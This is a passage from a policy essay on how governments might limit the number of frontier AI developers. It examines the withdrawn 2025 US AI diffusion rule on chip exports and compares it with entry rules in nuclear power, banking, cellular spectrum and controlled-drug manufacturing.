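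With an ordinary permit, the regulator has to discover and punish an illegal run, possibly after the model exists. Withholding chips would prevent the run from starting. The threat of this would be strongest against companies that haven't yet assembled their hardware. Belfield argues that the extra burden would be small, because developers already plan their runs carefully and assess the risks.

Established developers already have their chips, or contracts for them. A government could still act against OpenAI and Anthropic through the cloud companies they rent from, but officials would be reluctant to do so because it would cut off the developers' existing customers as well as their future training. Google owns its data centers, so the government could threaten only its future supply of chips.

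Controlling the five largest owners of AI computing power would not be enough either. The other 29 percent of the world's supply comes to more than 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 160 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, and some of it is in countries that would not take part.

Belfield acknowledges that the case for all of his proposals would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training made large concentrations of chips unnecessary. On current evidence, the leading developers still want as many chips as they can get, so a government that controlled the supply could keep a newcomer from joining them. It would be much harder for the government to use that control to remove an existing leading developer.

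## The 2025 US AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government came close to Belfield's idea of making advanced chips conditional on oversight. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on AI chip sales to all other countries, including allies. The rule was meant to control which of those countries could host the training of frontier models, and therefore where new developers could appear. It did not limit what American laboratories could train at home. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

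In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS justified the rule by saying it expected advanced models to help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and to support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected large economic and social benefits if vetted organizations ran the models securely. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, infers that one aim of the rule was to concentrate frontier training in the United States and countries it trusted.

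### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to export advanced data-center chips to any country, then relaxed or tightened that requirement based on the buyer's location and its parent company's headquarters. BIS (2025) lists 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers based there could receive chips without a license after signing a certification. For Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, officials would normally refuse applications.

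Every other country fell into a middle group, which included Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the European Union, according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Only ten of the EU's 27 members were partners, so a Polish company faced a limit on chip purchases that a German company did not.

The rule capped each middle-group country at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 when working with 16-bit numbers, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the same estimate.

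Officials would normally approve licenses until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. The cap was the same for India as for Malta. A government could raise its cap by up to 100 percent by giving assurances to Washington, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) therefore described the rule as turning chip sales into a diplomatic tool. The rule also exempted small orders, so any one buyer in the middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license.

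### Approved data-center operators

Companies could avoid the country caps if BIS approved them as operators. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's cap.

Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could apply for a "universal" approval to build data centers in any country outside the embargoed group. In return, they had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any single middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with 2 million H100-equivalents could therefore have placed 140,000 of them in India, nearly three times as many as all Indian buyers could have received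 under the country cap.

Companies headquartered in the middle group could apply for a "national" approval, which covered one company in one country. Its limit was scheduled to rise from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 100,000 by the end of that year, 270,000 by the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, according to the regulation and Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. Under Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier, which extends back one year, a company at its limit would barely have counted as a frontier developer.

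Both kinds of approved operator had to meet the US government's security standards for sensitive cloud computing and have an outside assessor certify their compliance every year. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year and end any dependence on advanced Chinese chips.

They also needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above the rule's compute threshold in the middle group or for a customer headquartered there. Without permission, they could only run finished models there or fine-tune existing ones with up to 25 percent of the operations used in the original training.

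### Closed models above 10^26 FLOP

BIS also required a license to export the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Officials would normally refuse the license if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and the partner countries. American and partner-country companies could still send their own weights to secure data centers in the middle group of countries.

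The control did not apply to open-weight models, or to closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the effective threshold would have risen as open models improved. A middle-group laboratory could also have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, which would have made them available to everyone, including China.

BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad if the data center used chips under US export controls. Gibson Dunn thought this claim would have covered nearly all closed models, but doubted that BIS could enforce it outside the United States. A Singaporean laboratory could have trained and used a model at home, but would have needed a US license to copy it to a data center in another country.

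Renting chips in a partner country would not have helped the Singaporean laboratory much. Buyers who used the partner-country exemption had to promise not to let companies headquartered in the middle group rent the chips to train such models. American cloud providers were supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the model abroad and, if so, apply for a license.

### A worked example

Saudi Arabia was in the middle group, and its oil company Aramco is on Epoch AI's list of developers that have trained very large models. The table shows how many chips a Saudi company could have received by each route and the largest training run those chips could complete in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, as assumed in the earlier permit example.

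| Route | Limit (million TPP) | H100s | 100-day run (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption, one buyer, one year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Country cap, all buyers, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Country cap, doubled by assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| National approval, one company, end of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| National approval, one company, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

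A buyer relying only on small orders would have needed almost five years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations with one year's allowance of chips. If a single company had obtained every chip under the country cap, it could have completed a run about a third the size of the one that produced xAI's Grok-3, but a second Saudi laboratory would have had no licensed chips. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward the cap, which would have favored countries that had bought early.

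National approval offered far more chips, but the operator could not use them for a closed frontier model without BIS's permission. The regulation did not restrict chips licensed under the country cap in this way, though officials could presumably have added the restriction as a license condition. A Saudi company would therefore have had to choose between a small number of chips with fewer restrictions and a large number that it could use mainly for running other companies' models. Even 320,000 H100s is about half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

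### Arguments over the rule

BIS argued that a three-year plan would give the industry predictability and slow the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters. The caps also made up for weak enforcement. Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in third countries, and BIS could not inspect every data center abroad. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the caps as a way to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China.

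Anthropic supported the rule in a submission, arguing that it would help the United States extend its lead by denying China powerful AI infrastructure. Anthropic also stood to gain from holding back potential foreign competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule was very unlikely to work and could have the opposite of its intended effect. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), from the newsletter SemiAnalysis, found that the rule narrowed real loopholes but arguably made it easier for a few American cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, to get chips for data centers overseas. The 7 percent limit supports this view because the amount it allows grows with a company's size.

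### Withdrawal and replacements

Most duties would have started on 15 May 2025, and some of the security requirements in January 2026. On 13 May, the department said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. A note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, reports that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement. An unofficial copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the conditions for approved operators, which suggests BIS had not yet published the repeal.

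The administration promoted exports through the American AI Exports Program and did not bring back country caps. PolicyRisk's *Uncle Sam Exports AI* notes that Commerce asked for public input on promoting AI exports. The administration also loosened its chip export policy toward China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The following month, BIS began case-by-case review of applications to sell China chips below 21,000 TPP, subject to a limit on memory speed (BIS 2026). The TPP ceiling is about a third above the H100's rating.

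According to licensing records cited by Lau and colleagues, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 75,000 for Alibaba. By chip count, this was more than seventeen times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a middle-group country over three years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 sales to China.

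Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in other countries, which the diffusion rule had tried to stop. In November 2026, Commerce issued a narrower rule to address this. Exporters now need a license for some chip shipments abroad if the receiving data center provides a lot of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator that already has the chips can also need a license if it starts using them for such a customer. The new rule would not affect a data center in Malaysia that serves only Malaysian companies, whereas the diffusion rule would have counted it toward a national cap.

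### The fight in Congress

Support for tougher laws grew in November 2026 because of reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, had helped China obtain restricted chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes three bills with sponsors from both parties. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and a revised version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or remote access to them. The Match Act would compel allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment.

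On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach all three to the annual defense bill, the last approval they needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, as they have every year for half a century. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, led a lobbying campaign that got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defense bill. The act would have let American companies buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China.

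These bills target China's developers and chipmakers, so they would do little to stop a new laboratory in India or Saudi Arabia. If they worked, they could weaken the six Chinese companies among the thirteen frontier developers in the generous count, but Chinese laboratories have kept releasing competitive models under earlier chip controls.

### Effect on the number of developers

The diffusion rule would probably not have removed any frontier developer. Seven of the thirteen existing developers are American, and they needed no export license for chips they used at home. The six Chinese companies already faced strict limits, though losing access to rented chips abroad would have hurt them. The rule would have mattered most to a future laboratory headquartered in the middle group of countries, which would have needed American permission to train a closed frontier model unless it used few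 chips. Laboratories in partner countries such as France and Japan would have faced no cap.

Companies never had to comply with the caps, so none of this was tested in practice. Nobody knows how readily BIS would have granted permission for frontier training, or how many governments would have given assurances to double their caps. Middle-group countries have not faced the caps since the withdrawal, although some still needed licenses under older rules, yet every developer in the late-2026 counts is American or Chinese. This is indirect evidence that a lack of money, staff or customers was holding back new laboratories there more than the caps would have, but eighteen months is a short time to build a frontier developer.

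The prediction that the rule would have helped Chinese chip suppliers is also untested. A country that had reached its cap would have had a good reason to buy Chinese chips, and these might have been good enough, since Meituan says it trained a very large model entirely on Chinese processors. The buyers would have been companies without American approval, because approved operators could not have relied on such chips. China's gains would have depended on whether its manufacturers could make enough chips for export as well as for its own laboratories.

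## Entry standards in nuclear power and banking

Nuclear power and banking in the United States have long records under entry standards, while the diffusion rule left almost none. Any company that meets the standard may build a reactor or open a bank, and no law limits the number of companies, yet for long periods almost no new ones entered either industry.

### Licensing a reactor

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires federal permission to build or run a commercial reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has handled these applications since 1975. For decades a utility needed a construction permit and then a separate operating license. It applied for the permit with a preliminary design and a study of the site, and the regulator reviewed safety and environmental effects and held a public hearing. The utility applied for the operating license when the plant was nearly complete,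 which could lead to another hearing. A utility could spend billions of dollars on a plant and then have to wait for permission to run it. The owners of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire finished their reactor in 1986 and got a full-power license in 1990.

The NRC created the combined license in 1989 to reduce that risk. The applicant settles the design, the site and the operating plans before construction starts, and afterwards has to show that it built what the commission approved.

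Southern Company received the first one, for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia, after a review of almost four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Approval for first nuclear new build in America*. The commissioners approved it 4–1 in February 2012. The commission had last approved the construction of a nuclear plant in 1978, CBS News' *Nuclear regulators OK 1st new plant since '78* reports. In between, utilities kept finishing reactors that already had permits. Vogtle's two older units started commercial operations in the late 1980s, according to Scheele's (2012) *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*. So approvals stopped for 34 years, while the number of working reactors kept rising until about 1990.

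Applicants pay the NRC by the hour for its review, and they also pay their own engineers and lawyers. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says that preparing and defending its first design cost more than $500 million. That would be less than 4 percent of the $14 billion that Southern expected to spend at Vogtle, but a start-up has to raise the money years before it sells anything.

### Why utilities stopped building

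Critics of the NRC blame its rules for the decline in new reactors. Safety requirements multiplied in the 1970s, and after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 the commission demanded changes to plants already under construction. Builders had to redo finished work while interest on their loans accumulated. CBS News says the accident brought new reactor orders "nearly to a halt".

But reactor orders had collapsed by 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities ordered dozens of reactors in 1973 and 1974 but only a few a year from 1975 to 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and borrowing had become expensive. Stricter rules were already raising costs when orders fell.

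The years after 2012 are better evidence, because several companies had licenses. When the commission approved Vogtle's new reactors, they were due to start as early as 2016 and 2017, but they started in 2023 and 2024, and the project cost more than $30 billion. In March 2012 the NRC also licensed two reactors at the Summer plant in South Carolina, according to NEED's *Licenses to Build Nuclear Reactors*. Their owners abandoned them half-built in 2017, after spending about $9 billion. Between 2015 and 2018 the commission licensed ten more reactors at six other sites, but none of the companies went ahead with construction. By then fracking had made natural gas so cheap that a gas-fired plant was a much better investment.

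Slow licensing may still be partly to blame. The companies behind those ten reactors applied between 2007 and 2009, some of them when gas was expensive, and got their licenses roughly seven to ten years later, partly because some changed their plans during the review. A two-year review would have given them an answer while a reactor still looked like a sensible investment, although judging by Vogtle and Summer, some of them would have regretted building one.

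### Lighter licensing since 2024

Congress tried to bring builders back with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which lowers the NRC's hourly fees for developers of advanced reactors and sets deadlines for reviewing new reactors at existing nuclear sites. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. That month the NRC approved a more powerful version of NuScale's reactor. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of a sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The review took about a year and a half, less than half as long as Vogtle's, but TerraPower chose the older two-step route and still needs a separate operating license.

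Reviews do seem to be getting faster, and newcomers are applying, but it is unclear whether they will build many reactors. NuScale's history suggests that approval alone is not enough. Its first design passed the NRC's safety review in 2020, but the group of western utilities that had planned to build the first plant cancelled the project in 2023 because the expected cost had risen. If a wave of construction does follow, economists will struggle to tell how much of it the shorter reviews caused, because developers have also gained other support. The federal government agreed to pay up to $2 billion toward TerraPower's plant, and technology companies that need electricity for data centers have promised to buy power from several reactor developers.

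### Starting a bank

The founders of an American bank need a charter from a state or from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency. They also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. And they have to raise capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or the FDIC do.

Applying to open a bank costs little compared with the capital required. Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks?*, found a median state filing fee of $3,000. They report minimum capital of $3 million in Georgia and $6 million in New Jersey, while New York might require more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. In practice, regulators have usually asked for at least $20 million since the 2008 financial crisis, twice the earlier minimum, according to industry advisers quoted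 by Seay and Mangulabnan (2026) of S&P Global. That increase was large for new banks, which averaged only $33 million in assets in their first year between 1994 and 2013. The FDIC also expects experienced directors and a detailed business plan. In 2009 it extended the period in which a new bank had to follow that plan from three years to seven, and in 2016 it went back to three.

Founders used to manage this in large numbers. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, count an average of 185 new banks a year from 1960 to 2006 and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. ("De novo" is the industry's term for a newly founded bank.)

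The OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026), which covers only national charters, records 138 applications and 116 approvals in 1998, but no applications in 2012, 2014 or 2015, so officials had no new applications to refuse in those years. Jonathan Gould, the current Comptroller, blames his predecessors for the lack of applicants because he thinks regulators had made it clear that newcomers "need not apply". That is possible, since few founders would spend a year on an application they expected regulators to reject. But approvals had already fallen to 25 by 2002, well before the financial crisis and the rules that followed it.

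### Interest rates, rules or technology

Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, tried to measure how much of the collapse in new banks would have happened without new regulation. They looked at every American county in every year from 1976 to 2013. No new bank opened in 97 percent of these almost 118,000 combinations of county and year. Their model, an ordered probit, estimates how the chance of getting no new bank, one, or several depends on local conditions such as population and income, the interest rate the Federal Reserve steers, and which major banking laws were in force. A second version starts in 1999 and adds data on unemployment and residents' credit records.

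Interest rates matter more to new banks than to established ones. New banks have no loans from years when rates were higher, and they keep much more of their money in short-term lending to other banks (22 percent of assets, against 4 percent at small established banks). When short-term rates fall to near zero, as they did after 2008, new banks earn almost nothing on that lending.

The authors then asked the model what would have happened under different conditions. One variable switches on in 2010, the year of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law that followed the crisis, and stands for anything new since then that the other variables miss. The version that starts in 1999 gave these results:

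| Economic conditions | Post-2010 change | Predicted new banks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Off | 136 (actual figure: 145) |
| 2013 | Off | 34 |
| 2006 | On | 9 |

Replacing the 2006 economy with that of 2013, with no change in regulation, removes 75 percent of new banks. Making only the post-2010 regulatory change removes 94 percent. The two figures add up to more than 100 because either change alone would deter many of the same founders.

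The first figure, which gets most of the attention, depends on a modelling choice. Adams and Gramlich use the logarithm of the interest rate, which gives great weight to changes near zero. The economy accounts for 61 to 86 percent of the decline in most of their alternative versions, but for less when they use the interest rate itself. They treat that lower estimate as a lower bound.

The second figure is weak evidence about regulation, because the years after 2010 also brought near-zero interest rates and a new fear of risk. The paper concludes that regulation alone could have caused anywhere from none of the decline to 93 percent of it. It offers some evidence against blaming rules for new banks in particular, since established banks also opened far fewer branches in new places at the same time, and the FDIC's seven-year rule didn't apply to them.

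Later events fit poorly with the interest-rate explanation. Jones and colleagues show that community banks earned more as the Federal Reserve raised its rate from near zero to more than 5 percent between March 2022 and July 2023, but only nine new banks opened in 2023. Adams and Gramlich's model predicts the same number for a healthy economy with the post-2010 change included, so that change, whatever it was, persisted after interest rates rose.

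Jones and colleagues think technology was the main cause of the decline in new banks. Large banks can spread the cost of a good mobile app over millions of customers, and they no longer need a branch to reach a small town, so a new local bank has less to offer. In their model of yearly totals since 1960, investment in information technology has the largest effect. Rules matter too, but less than they used to. Under 2023 conditions, the model predicts that a typical reduction in regulation would add four new banks a year and a typical reduction in starting capital would add seven. For both together, the article gives 13 in one place and five or six in another. Either increase would leave the yearly total far below 185.

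These results are suggestive at best. They rest on only 64 yearly observations, and technology spending rose for most of that time, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that changed gradually. Technology spending is no longer statistically significant in a version of the model that adds a measure of how many customers bank online. The study measures regulation by the number of pages in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules, which covers farming and aviation as well as banks.

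### The return of applicants

The officials who took over in 2025 wanted more new banks. The OCC received one application in 2024, 18 in 2025 and 22 in 2026 up to 5 August. It approved 14 of those in 2026, more than in any full year since 2008. Technology had not become more favorable to small banks, and interest rates had already been high for two years, so the change in officials' attitude probably explains much of the increase.

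However, the OCC's total includes trust banks. PYMNTS's *The Crypto Charter Scorecard* (2026) explains that many cryptocurrency and financial technology firms seek trust charters so that they can hold customers' assets without the full regulation of a deposit-taking bank. It counts 14 applications related to digital assets in 2025. OCC (2026) reports that one full-service national bank has opened, the first in five years.

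The formation of ordinary community banks is recovering more slowly. Eight groups applied for deposit insurance in the first half of 2026 and four banks opened, compared with three in all of 2025, according to Seay and Mangulabnan. Regulators have approved two banks with less than $20 million in capital since the start of 2025. In August the FDIC promised a first answer within 120 days, although Mondaq's *Bank Charter Update* (2026) warns applicants that the shorter timetable does not mean a weaker review.

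Meanwhile, the number of banks keeps falling. In the last quarter of 2025, one bank opened and 36 disappeared in mergers, leaving 4,336, according to American Banker's *Banks close 2025 with strong profits, higher lending*. By the third quarter of 2026 there were 4,205. Sanneh (2026), in *De novo applications are up, but the tide isn't turning back*, cites research suggesting that even sharp deregulation would not restore pre-crisis numbers.

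### How far the comparison reaches

These cases offer some encouragement to a government that hopes to limit AI developers through a demanding standard, because entry can fall almost to zero without anyone setting a cap. But nobody can say how much of the drop in either industry the standards caused. Officials could not have predicted the result, and the free-entry model suggests why, since changes in costs and demand also affect the number of firms. Utilities also kept running their existing reactors, and existing banks disappeared only gradually, through mergers.

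Banks and nuclear operators depend on the government in ways that AI developers don't. The FDIC pays depositors when an insured bank fails, so it has good reason to demand capital. It also has great power over new banks, because few people would deposit money in a bank without insurance. Federal law similarly limits what nuclear operators owe after an accident. No agency guarantees a frontier developer's customers against loss, so officials can't keep new developers out by withholding a guarantee. Control over advanced chips would be the nearest substitute.

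A reactor also stays in one place, where inspectors can visit it and opponents can find it. ENR's *Measuring the Significance of A New Nuclear Powerplant License* reports that nine environmental groups announced a court challenge to Vogtle the day before the 2012 vote. But an AI developer can rent computing power in another state or country. An American household can't buy electricity from a reactor in China, but it can use a Chinese AI model over the internet, so a freeze on American developers would leave foreign ones free to serve the same customers.

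Technology changes slowly in nuclear power and banking. A reactor can earn money for 40 years under its first license, so the halt in approvals after 1978 did little harm to utilities that already had reactors. In AI, at the growth rate in Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run would become about 450 times larger during a licensing review as long as the Vogtle nuclear plant's. If each new model needed its own license, a slow licensing office would block new models from OpenAI and Google as well as from start-ups. If the license covered the company instead, only newcomers would have to wait.

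## Government-set numbers in spectrum and controlled substances

Federal officials have had the power to set the number of companies in mobile telephony and in the manufacture of controlled substances, whereas nuclear power and banking became hard to enter without anyone setting a number. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio use, once allowed exactly two cellular carriers in each area. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) decides how many companies may make drugs such as morphine in bulk.

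### Two carriers per market

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other, so governments usually give one company exclusive use of a band of frequencies in each area. They can fit in more companies by dividing the available frequencies, known as spectrum, into narrower bands, but each company can then carry fewer calls at once. Before cellular networks, the shortage of spectrum was severe, and the National Academies describe customers in New York who waited years for a mobile telephone or never got one.

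In 1981 the FCC decided to license two cellular carriers in each of 734 markets, and reserved one of the two licenses for the local telephone company. In RCR Wireless' *Cellular licenses*, the official who designed the award process recalls that the commission took 40 megahertz and divided it, after "a negotiation" between the wish for competition and the needs of other radio users.

The FCC held hearings to choose among rival applicants in the 30 largest markets, then turned to lotteries. The lotteries drew nearly 400,000 applications, many from people who did not intend to run a network. One group won the Cape Cod license and sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. Congress authorized auctions in 1993, although *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1995) traces the proposal to 1951. The FCC later calculated that hearings had taken an average of 720 days,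 lotteries 412 and auctions 233.

The two-carrier rule kept prices high. *Concerns About Competition in the Cellular Telephone Service Industry*, a 1992 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found only limited competition in some markets but no evidence of collusion. The economists Philip Parker and Lars-Hendrik Röller later estimated that prices had been well above what two independent rivals would have charged, especially where the same companies faced each other in many markets or owned stakes in each other's businesses.

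A third competitor first entered because the two-carrier limit did not cover dispatch radio. The FCC let a company that provided dispatch service for taxis and trucks, later called Nextel, rebuild its network on the cellular pattern. The FCC then opened much more spectrum because it considered a market of two "less than fully competitive", and it issued the first of the new licenses in June 1995. By then the two-carrier market had lasted almost twelve years. Subscribers had grown from about 92,000 in 1984 to 24 million a decade later, which nobody at the FCC had predicted when it set the limit at two.

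By the late 1990s, more than three-quarters of Americans lived in markets with at least five mobile carriers. Carriers' average revenue per minute fell from about 47 cents in 1994 to 11 cents in 2002. In the free-entry model described earlier, going from two firms to five halves the price, so a fall of three-quarters suggests that better technology and heavier use also mattered. The original carriers still had more than 80 percent of the market when the FCC reviewed its rules in 1999, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC KEEPS SPECTRUM CAP FOR URBAN MARKETS*.

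### From a limit to a guideline

In 1994 the FCC limited each company to 45 megahertz in any one area, rather than continuing to fix the number of carriers directly. About 180 megahertz was available for mobile telephony, so each area had to have at least four owners. The commission abolished the limit at the start of 2003. Two large mergers then reduced the six national carriers to four by the end of 2005.

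Regulators now examine a merger or spectrum sale more closely if it would give one company about a third of the suitable spectrum in a market. A binding one-third limit would guarantee only three owners, compared with four under a one-quarter limit, but the FCC doesn't treat the new figure as binding. When it approved a sale of spectrum to AT&T in May 2026, it calculated that AT&T would hold up to 405 megahertz in some places, above the 385 that triggers a review. AT&T would also pass the one-third mark for low-frequency spectrum, which travels farthest, in markets with about 65 percent of the population. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) calls these tests "not a hard cap" and found little risk of harm to competition.

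### The attempt to create a fourth carrier

In 2011 and 2014, regulators opposed mergers that would have left three national wireless carriers. In 2019 the Justice Department accepted such a merger, between T-Mobile and Sprint, on condition that the companies help the satellite television company Dish become the fourth carrier. The proposed settlement would give Dish more than 9 million prepaid customers, access to at least 20,000 cell sites and hundreds of shops, and use of T-Mobile's network for seven years while it built its own (Justice Department, 2019). Before the merger closed in April 2020, the economist White (2020) doubted that Dish could replace Sprint, partly because it had no telecom customers of its own.

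In 2023 Dish asked the court to relax the terms, and the Justice Department agreed to amend them. The proposed amendment kept the stated purpose of "enabling the entry of another national facilities-based mobile wireless network operator", and the department recorded the companies' promise not to claim hardship later.

The arrangement collapsed in 2025. In May the FCC opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar, Dish's parent company, was building its network fast enough and using its spectrum. EchoStar withheld interest payments that month and considered bankruptcy, then agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. Neenan (2025), in *America Loses Dish, a National Wireless Carrier, in 2025*, puts the sales at $42.6 billion. EchoStar kept the Boost Mobile brand but now relies largely on AT&T's network.

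On 30 June 2026 Dish Wireless, the subsidiary that had built the network, filed for bankruptcy. The Justice Department told the court that "no available outcome" would let EchoStar keep running a network, according to Fierce Network's *EchoStar off hook for operating own mobile network*, and on 14 July a judge ended the obligation. The rest of the settlement expires in April 2027.

Dish and its creditors disagree about whether the government or the company ended the fourth network. Dish says the FCC forced it to sell the spectrum. Wireless Estimator's *Judge ends EchoStar's obligation to build its own mobile network* (2026) reports that American Tower, which owns many of the towers Dish rented, says the sale was voluntary. Each account has some support. EchoStar had 7.5 million wireless customers at the end of 2025, fewer than Dish had been promised in 2019, so the business was weak. But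 EchoStar stopped paying interest within weeks of the FCC opening its inquiry, so one part of the government was undermining a competitor that another part had set up.

The sale also resembles the earlier auction example, in which an existing firm outbids a newcomer for a vacant place. Spectrum was worth more to AT&T than to a struggling rival, partly because AT&T needed it to serve its many customers and perhaps also because buying it took it away from a rival.

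Economists disagree about what the merger did to prices. Hazlett and Crandall's *No ‘Cozy Triopoly’* (2024) finds that customers have paid less and received better service since 2020. The research firm Rewheel, whose report Total Telecom summarizes, finds that US prices stopped falling after the merger, or fell much more slowly, while they kept falling elsewhere. Both could be right, since prices can fall and still be higher than they would have been with four strong carriers. Rewheel's comparison with other countries addresses that question more directly, but it can't rule out other causes of the slowdown, such as the inflation that began in 2021.

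A fourth network may still come from a different company. In its other May 2026 *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, the FCC approved SpaceX's purchase and predicted that the company's satellites would compete with the ground-based carriers. SpaceX expects to receive the licenses around the end of November 2027.

### Limiting the makers of controlled drugs

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 limits the number of drug manufacturers to prevent theft, whereas spectrum rules limit the number of licensees because spectrum is scarce. Section 823 of title 21 of the U.S. Code directs the DEA to guard against drugs reaching the illegal market by limiting bulk manufacturers of the most strictly controlled drugs to a number that can produce "an adequate and uninterrupted supply of these substances under adequately competitive conditions". The argument that having fewer AI developers would reduce the risk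 of theft uses the same reasoning.

That instruction's two goals, preventing theft and preserving competition, conflict because a single factory would be the easiest to guard but would have no competitors. A DEA regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Application for bulk manufacture of Schedule I and II substances*, mostly resolves the conflict in favor of entry. It does not require the agency to limit the number of manufacturers merely because fewer could meet demand, as long as controls against theft remain effective. The law therefore works more like an entry standard than a cap, although officials can still cite adequate supply when refusing an applicant. The regulation also requires the DEA to announce each application publicly, and existing makers of the drug may object.

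### One grower of research cannabis

Cannabis for research is the clearest example of the law producing a single supplier. The University of Mississippi began growing it for the federal government in 1968 and remained the only authorized source for more than fifty years.

In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to grow cannabis for researchers who wanted another supplier. A DEA administrative law judge recommended approving him in 2007, but the agency refused in 2009. It found Mississippi's supply adequate and considered the market competitive enough, because Craker could bid to become the sole supplier when the government contract next came up. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

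In 2016 the DEA announced that it would accept more growers of marijuana for research. About thirty applied, but three years later it had approved none, partly because a Justice Department legal opinion had concluded that the DEA's plan would breach a 1961 drug treaty unless a government agency took control of the crops. The Scottsdale Research Institute, an Arizona applicant, went to court in 2019 to force an answer. The DEA issued new rules in December 2020 and began approving other growers in 2021.

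Meanwhile, most states had legalized medical cannabis. Researchers complained that the government's cannabis was weak and sometimes moldy, and that it barely resembled what patients were buying. Mississippi had little reason to improve it, since scientists could not lawfully buy from anyone else.

### Quotas and shortages

The DEA also sets a national limit each year on how much of each drug companies can make, then divides it among manufacturers. Under the U.S. Code's *Production Quotas For Controlled Substances*, each manufacturer's share depends partly on its current sales and the national trend, which favors companies that already sell a lot. The DEA must set shares for the coming year by 1 December, and a manufacturer can ask for more during the year.

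The weakness of this system became visible in 2017 and 2018, when hospitals ran short of injectable painkillers. Market forces, not the statutory limit on bulk makers, had given Pfizer more than half of the US supply. When manufacturing problems at its Kansas plant cut production, its rivals could not simply replace the missing drugs, because the DEA had sized their quotas to their own expected sales. The agency had also cut the national totals for many opioids in both years because of the overdose crisis. In April 2018 Pfizer gave up part of its quota, and the DEA passed it to three other manufacturers.

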